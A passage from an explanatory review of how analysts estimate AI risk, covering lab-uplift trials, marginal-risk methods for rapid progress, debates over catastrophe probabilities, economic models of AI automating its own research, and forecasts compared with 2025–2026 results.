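Trials also go out of date. In a post for METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, an organiser of the laboratory trial noted that four new frontier models came out during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposed running such a trial about every six months, but only where developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

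*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, shows how quickly the result became outdated. The trial's original records credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials for one task, and only 12 of them completed it, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used materials and a method that could have worked. Success at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), and bad advice from the AI models was part of the problem. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

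Even an up-to-date trial does not measure the risk of a disaster. To connect the two, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. The median respondent had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. After learning the true figure, respondents lowered their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate would be 0.7 percent, roughly double the original 0.3, so they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill. In the first survey, the middle half of the risk estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

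The pace of progress matters in analysing misuse risk too. Shah and colleagues propose preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability. The METR post separates the date when safeguards must work from the earlier date when a company must start building them, and recommends starting before any trial shows an urgent need. But pace is only one input to an estimate of misuse risk, and the method becomes much harder to use when pace is the danger under study.

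### The same steps applied to rapid progress

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the added harm if a set of AI capabilities arrives three years early. Threat identification is already difficult, because AI can outrun society's preparations without anyone wanting it to. Chip makers, investors, researchers and governments all contribute, and the damage comes about in many separate ways, including crime, accidents and sudden unemployment. Shah and colleagues found that structural risks, which pose a similar problem, often need a separate approach for each risk, and left them out of their technical plan.

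To describe the existing risk, the analyst needs a normal pace of progress to compare with. Suppose a capability arrives in 2027, when past trends pointed to 2029, forecasters expected 2030, and regulators will be ready in 2032. It is two, three or five years early, depending on the comparison. Better data could correct the trend or the forecast, but the analyst would still have to choose which comparison to use. Measuring from 2032, for example, assumes that AI ought to wait for regulators.

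Someone analysing misuse can inspect today's defences, but the defences relevant to capabilities a few years away are still being built. People may start that work sooner because of the analyst's warning, so the analyst also has to predict how they will respond to it.

Evidence of the marginal risk from rapid progress is even harder to obtain. Researchers can withhold AI from half the participants in a trial, but they cannot slow AI progress for half the world and compare the results. There are also few comparable cases in history. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that terrorists have carried out enough attacks for an analyst to fit a trend line to the death tolls. AI has caused too few deaths for that, and a trend based on them would describe today's systems, while people are mostly worried about later ones.

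Forecasts of AI progress can also change how fast it happens. A credible prediction that AI will soon automate research may attract investors and alarm rivals, bringing the capability even sooner than predicted. The same prediction might instead persuade a government to restrict development, which would delay the capability and make a useful forecast look wrong.

Faster progress helps defenders as well as attackers, and it brings forward unrelated benefits such as medicines. In the hospital example, suppose AI improves much faster than expected, so that attempts double to 200 a year and 2 percent of them succeed. Four attacks then succeed each year, three more than before AI. If the hospitals' defences are half finished and block only 40 percent of the additional successes, the added harm is $360 million a year, nine times the original estimate. But if defenders use the better AI to repair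 their systems quickly and block 95 percent, the added harm is $30 million a year, less than at the slower pace. So even an analyst who knew exactly how fast AI would improve could not tell from that alone whether the hospitals would be worse off.

The same change in the pace of AI progress would affect banks, power networks and laboratories at once, altering the number of misuse attempts, the success rate and the share blocked for each.

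### Differences of kind and of degree

Misuse analysis has problems of its own, so this contrast is easy to exaggerate. Jackson and colleagues, whose report appeared in September 2026, brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They concentrated on catastrophic misuse and some ways people could lose control of AI, which are risks that ought to suit the method best. They still found serious problems at nearly every stage.

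Most existing risk models describe one attack against fixed defences, although attackers and defenders respond to each other within days or even hours. An analyst can add these responses only by estimating more quantities, and the number of relationships between quantities grows faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities have ten pairwise relationships, and ten have 45. Most analysts avoid estimating these relationships by assuming the quantities are independent, which is seldom true. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it from detection.

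The evidence is also poor. Records of cyberattacks often omit whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will become harder to know how well attackers would have done without it, so researchers may have to recruit people and withhold AI from them to make the comparison. The AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, so analysts cannot check the models against past events, as insurers can with floods. Analysts can also model only the scenarios they think of, which led several participants to suspect that current methods give a lower bound on the risk.

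Misuse and rapid progress therefore share most of their difficulties:

| Difficulty | Misuse | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the cause | An attacker follows a limited number of paths | Many organisations contribute, and harm follows many paths | Degree |
| Adaptation | Attackers and defenders respond to each other | Developers, investors and governments also respond | Degree |
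| Past cases | Many small attacks, no AI-enabled catastrophe | Few comparable periods of technological change | Degree |
| Effect of forecasts | A warning may change the defences | A warning may change both the defences and the pace | Degree |
| Benefits | A company can sometimes block attackers and keep serving everyone else | Slowing general progress delays benefits for everyone | Degree |
| Baseline | Disputed, but a trial can recreate it | Disputed, partly a value judgement, and impossible to recreate | Kind |
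| Relation to other risks | One risk among several | Changes the size of all the others | Kind |

The risk from rapid progress involves no attacker, but neither did the reactor accidents that engineers studied in 1975. The engineers could trace those accidents because a reactor has a known set of parts, whereas AI can affect almost any part of society. Analysts can narrow that difference by studying a smaller part of society. Benefits are also hard to separate from harms in some cases of misuse. For example, once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot block criminals while still serving scientists.

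The two differences of kind are harder to resolve. An analyst could not learn from more data which pace to count as normal, and no experiment can create a slower world for comparison. Adding rapid progress to misuse as a separate item would also still count the same harm twice, however good the data.

### Whether to trust an overall probability

An analyst who cannot build an estimate from its parts could ask experts for the total. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, showing them one another's reasoning along the way. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race one another and become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual.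 Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The risks also overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They aren't independent, because one chain of events could count under several headings, such as a race that led a company to release a dangerous model, which criminals then used in a cyberattack. So the 16.6 percent is evidence that experts take racing seriously, but it doesn't measure how much harm a slower race would prevent.

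Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. (Kapoor also led the work on marginal risk.) In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and two of them are unavailable here. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technology and politics.

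That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12 percent or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

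Past accuracy does not show whose estimates of rare dangers to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except that he never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. The second would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger, but such events would hardly ever affect his score. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse. His error could still have huge consequences for policy, because if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a 1 percent chance could seem to justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments owe people a better explanation than a guess before restricting their freedom.

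They still think people can usefully predict AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, if the questions are clear, because the answers arrive soon enough to show who predicts well. For the risk from rapid progress, forecasters can build a track record on when capabilities arrive, as Steinhardt's did, but not on how likely an early arrival is to end in catastrophe.

*Doom Debates*, a podcast on AI risk, argued in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and needs no past cases. This criticism misses their main point, because they accept that people can assign such probabilities in principle but dispute whether governments should act on them. Still, an official who refuses to use a number will probably use a word such as "negligible",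 which is also a rough estimate, and a vaguer one.

A stronger objection came from Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay first appeared. He pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know this if the risk is impossible to estimate. They wanted policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but that is a principle about government and can't be used to estimate the risk.

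Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if everybody agreed on the number. A government deciding whether to act needs to know how much its action would change the risk. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger by building it, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. An analyst can still compare two specific policies without that baseline, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach was useless. But a government could not use a single probability of disaster from rapid progress to work out whether slowing AI by six months would do more good than spending the same effort on defences.

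### Alternatives to a single estimate

One alternative is to write scenarios. An analyst describes a few detailed futures in which AI advances at different speeds, and works out what hospitals, regulators and others would have to do in each. Scenarios are good at exposing hidden assumptions, such as a plan that depends on a regulator hiring 200 specialists by 2028. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, arguing that lawmakers should learn from history, modelling and simulations as well as from harms that have already happened.

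Analysts can't work out from scenarios alone how much to spend on preparing for each future, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to combine scenarios with numbers. In one method they review, analysts choose representative attacks and estimate the frequency, chance of success and damage of each, with and without AI. Analysts could use the same method to compare slow and fast progress, estimating the harm at each pace without estimating how likely each pace is.

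A government may still have to choose before anyone can agree on those likelihoods, a situation that planners call deep uncertainty. It can then look for a policy that turns out tolerably in all the futures it considers plausible, even if the policy is not the best in any of them. Suppose a programme to protect hospitals costs $100 million a year and prevents nine-tenths of the harm that AI adds. In the earlier example, this harm was $40 million a year with slow progress and $360 million with fast progress and half-finished defences. The government's total yearly losses would be:

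| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | $40 million | $360 million |
| Programme | $104 million | $136 million |

The programme wastes $64 million a year if progress is slow, but going without it costs an extra $224 million if progress is fast. A government that wants to limit the cost of its worst possible mistake would therefore buy the programme without needing a forecast. One that wants to minimise its average loss would buy it if the chance of fast progress is above about 22 percent, so two officials who put that chance at 30 and 80 percent can vote for the same budget.

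Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter, because they want policies that help even if AI adds no danger. The programme would pass if it also prevented more than half of the ordinary attacks, which already cost the hospitals $200 million a year. It would fail if it prevented only attacks that depend on AI, just as most insurance would fail if the disaster never came. Their test is good for finding measures that almost everyone can support, but a government that used only this test would leave some serious risks uncovered.

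Planning for the worst mistake has the opposite weakness. If someone adds a future in which AI causes unlimited damage, almost any precaution looks worthwhile. Planners therefore still have to judge probabilities when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include. But they can make their mistakes easier to correct. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators who set thresholds for regulation include a way to change them later, and even to replace the measure they are based on.

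Another approach is to study one affected area at a time. In a hospital network, for example, an analyst can name the likely attackers, inspect the defences, and ask engineers how long repairs will take. Most of the marginal-risk framework then works again, and the analyst can vary the assumed pace of AI progress. This is probably the most useful way to begin, because hospital managers can act on the result without taking a view on human extinction.

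Analyses of separate areas can miss what happens when rapid progress affects all of them together. Suppose hospitals and water companies each need 1,000 security engineers for two years, and the country has only 1,000. Analysts who studied each sector separately would conclude that its defences could be ready in two years, but one sector would have to wait four years for its defences to be ready. Analysts therefore need to look at the areas together, and if they only combine existing studies, they will still leave out the areas nobody has studied.

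Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models instead of trying to perfect one. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but both show that repairing old software would help more than training staff, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. The workshop's participants also thought that analysts should update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not just on fixed dates. Such changes come more often when progress is fast, and participants already doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

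All these approaches need a range of speeds to test. Analysts disagree most about the top of that range, because it depends on how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

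## 2023 to 2026: models of AI speeding up AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out how long each redesign would take. A few computer scientists wrote equations for the process from the 1980s onwards, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but their work remained little known. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report on when AGI might arrive, instead estimated how much computation training AGI would take and assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at steady rates until somebody could afford the training.

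Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced those steady rates with a feedback loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023). In his model, research spending determines how fast chips and algorithms improve, and AI takes over a growing share of the research long before it can do everything a person can. The old trend lines leave out any help from AI because people did nearly all the research in the years they cover.

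Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to the point where it could do all of them. By "readily" he meant that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year. His best guess was that getting from the first point to the second would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Takeoff would last almost six years with fivefold annual growth and two years with hundredfold growth.

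Davidson gave takeoff about a 15 percent chance of lasting less than a year and a 60 percent chance of lasting less than five, and warned that new arguments could easily change his figures. So takeoff could be very short even without the sudden leap in ability that Christiano had argued was unlikely. Davidson's main reason for expecting a longer takeoff was that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so the first 20 percent of tasks may be far easier to automate than the rest. A longer takeoff would also begin earlier, and the extra help from AI would make AGI arrive sooner.

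Davidson expected companies to take about ten years to adopt AI across most of the economy, compared with about three for the capabilities to develop. He thought AI research would be an exception, because AI companies know their own work well and face fewer obstacles to automating it.

### The growth equation

Later models mostly study a narrower loop in which AI improves only software. New chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can put better software to work almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

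Let A be the level of software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let R be research effort. In suitable units, a standard model from the economics of innovation is:

growth rate of A = R^a × A^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much faster software improves when more researchers work on it, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If people do the research, R grows slowly. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

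growth rate of A = A^(a−b)

Growth therefore accelerates only if a is greater than b. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, small differences between a and b have these effects:

| a | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 93% | 45 months |
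| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 107% | 84 months |

With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the doubling times shrink fast enough that an infinite number of doublings fits into about seven and a half years. Software can't improve without limit, because a given chip can do only so much useful work. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, and adds that the equation omits the generation time, which is the time it takes to build a new AI system, put it to work and collect its improvements. If the generation time can't fall below, say, a month, growth can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can now take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model after its main training.

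Meeting the condition does not guarantee what people would call an explosion. In the accelerating case above, software would have to become ten billion times better before its rate of improvement rose tenfold, and it might well reach its limits first.

Progress could still be fast even if the condition isn't met. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day, so the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ a few thousand researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models and that no computing power is left for customers.

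If automation multiplied research effort by only a thousand, with a at 0.5 and b at 0.6, software would at first improve about 32 times as fast as before, and still 16 times as fast after ten doublings. Growth would be slowing the whole time, but it would still seem fast to regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect an abrupt change for a similar reason. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. This makes little difference while AI's share is tiny, but a very large difference once the two amounts are similar.

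### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio a/b the returns to research, or r, and acceleration requires r to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They compared the number of papers published in three fields with how quickly each field's software had improved. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) extended below 1, in one case to 0.38.

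Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, software progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

An average a of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Economists usually assume the rate would less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If a were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

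Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. Language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. Their figures imply that research inputs grew slightly faster than software improved, which gives an r of about 0.96. But this method misses academic research that OpenAI used but didn't pay for. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate.

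Both methods rely on data from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some advances help only in very large training runs, so analysts may credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power, as Chan and colleagues warn. That would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

A may also be the wrong measure. In most of these models, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have little impact on the world. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, models that include only the number of researchers could underestimate the acceleration.

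A less controversial finding is that software progress slows down when the number of human researchers stays constant and AI doesn't help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies for this, including *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Whether AI labour would reverse the slowdown is still open. Shah and colleagues judged the evidence from an earlier Epoch study inconclusive, but thought acceleration plausible enough that people should prepare for it.

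### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The timetable above does not account for AI research needing experiments as well as ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers will be waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill adjusted their own estimates for this. They estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, and used that share to measure how much computing power matters to research. Research effort then equals computing power^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), so doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26 percent. The adjustment divides a by three and brings every estimate of r below 1. With the averages Chan and colleagues used, each doubling would then take about 46 percent longer than the last, instead of 24 percent less time.

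That formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and chips. Researchers might compensate for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully, or they might be unable to. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they examined how far the companies shifted towards it in response. The elasticity of substitution measures this shift. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a lack of chips, and if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

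Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Their second accounted for the growing size of the best models, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the model that researchers want to improve. It gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could cause the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu found fairly implausible.

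The data cannot show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and, for lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the result, but a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong.

More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This does not solve the problem if companies use the same efficiency gains to train more powerful models, because useful experiments would then have to grow as well. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. Chan and colleagues point out that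 researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve those predictions.

Even a real bottleneck may leave room for a great deal of acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula of this kind:

research output = (½ × chips^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p)

When p is negative, chips and labour each limit what the other can achieve. If chips stay at 1 and labour grows without limit, output approaches (½)^(1/p), which is 32 when p is −0.2, 4 when p is −0.5 and 2 when p is −1. The first value is close to Davidson's figure of about 30 for the speed-up in software progress from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. A thirtyfold acceleration would overwhelm most institutions even if it went no further, but a twofold one might be manageable. Nobody has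 measured p well enough to tell which to expect.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Work that AI cannot automate sets a similar limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding instantaneous, researchers can spend all their time on the other half, but they can complete at most twice as many projects. If AI could do 90 percent of the work, the limit would be ten times as many.

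Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, useful code could at most have doubled. So either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code adds little.

If code and other work can partly substitute for each other, research output might equal code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, would then make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). If AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and productivity only doubles. Code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or an experimental feature, would reduce the figure further.

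Making researchers more productive speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor, because experiments still need chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort. At that share, making researchers 2.8 times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.4, which is a noticeable acceleration but far less than eightfold.

Automation may also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to most improve the parts of model training where it can check results easily. If those parts account for half the cost of training and AI makes them almost free, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until AI can improve the rest. But the remaining tasks need not prevent explosive progress if AI keeps learning to do them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation can overcome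 such bottlenecks, though they note a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities and asked whether the result was above 1:

- the returns to research, which they took to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year
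- the increase in research productivity when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests
- the response of that index to more efficient software, which they put at about 6.5

The loop sustains itself only if a one-point improvement in AI raises research productivity by at least 15 percent (1/6.5). From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each one-point improvement has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, a little over half of what the loop needs. They thought this figure was rising and did not rule out that it would soon reach 15 percent.

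The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress, for which they list several estimates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the loop is already strong enough. If research inputs have been growing tenfold while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 32 percent. Faster growth in inputs is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

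The models settle one part of the old takeoff debate by showing that an intelligence explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research, and that diminishing returns do not rule one out. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The models still give opposite results for different plausible values of a few inputs. The most important are the rate of software progress, the amount of computing power that useful experiments need, and the share of the work that AI cannot do. Much of the missing evidence on these inputs is inside AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI.

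A self-sustaining loop might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at medicine or management. A rapid rise in AI research output would then be a poor guide to when AI will affect hospitals or the labour market.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model of the loop. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste eases the chip shortage, because a researcher whose experiments succeed twice as often needs half as many chips to get the same results.

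The model describes AI progress as a series of milestones. An automated coder can take over all of a company's programming. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating" AI is better than leading experts at nearly every task. As systems approach each milestone, they do more of the research, which changes how soon the next one arrives.

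Nobody knows the right values for the inputs, so the forecasters give them ranges and generate many possible futures. They can then discard the futures that do not match what has happened, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November 2026, they kept only the futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a figure based on their interpretation of METR's measurements at Anthropic. When they also required this factor to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast arrival of the superhuman researcher moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was less steep than the rise in a typical future they had kept. Discarding futures in this way can correct a bad guess about an input, but not a mistake in how the model connects the inputs.

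### A survey of forecasters

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to judge how likely acceleration was and what effects it would have. The experts had done technical AI research or forecast AI progress.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. This required effective compute to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. Tripling the overall pace is especially hard if only software speeds up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power. If computing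 power kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve five times as fast.

The median expert gave the tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. METR then asked how likely it would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. Success on research tasks lasting a day would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many of them already expected it by 2027. The experts in the study thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

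The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such changes.

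There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. METR also acknowledged that its experts did not represent the field. But the pattern suggests that better estimates of research returns would settle only part of the disagreement about the risk of rapid progress. These forecasters could largely agree on how likely AI progress was to speed up given strong enough evidence of AI's research ability, and still disagree by a factor of dozens about what the world would have to prepare for.

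## 2025 and 2026: forecasts compared with what happened

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with 18 months of results. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

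In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He later reviewed his own forecasts as well, and thought they had been better than most but had still underestimated the pace of AI progress.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The panel has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025, so he can compare his answers with the other members'.

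One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of them by 2030. Todd expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, so AI passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early.

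Corrections to the test may explain some of that jump. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. If every error had led graders to reject a correct answer, a perfect system could have scored only 58 percent before the update. But a score of 94 percent on the corrected test leaves little doubt that the forecasts were too low.

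Programming forecasts were too low by a similar margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey that included a question on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

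The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the best score from one to five, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five, which is a smaller improvement.

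METR's 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives panellists' forecasts of this horizon for the end of 2026, collected from 20 April to 11 May. The starting level was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked plausible in October.

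On that question, superforecasters expected slightly more progress than experts did, and Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed. Todd's ranking of the groups is therefore less well supported than his finding that they all underestimated the pace of progress.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed an annual rate of $100 billion in July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* gives the same $100 billion rate. Todd may have overestimated revenue growth, because his median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion.

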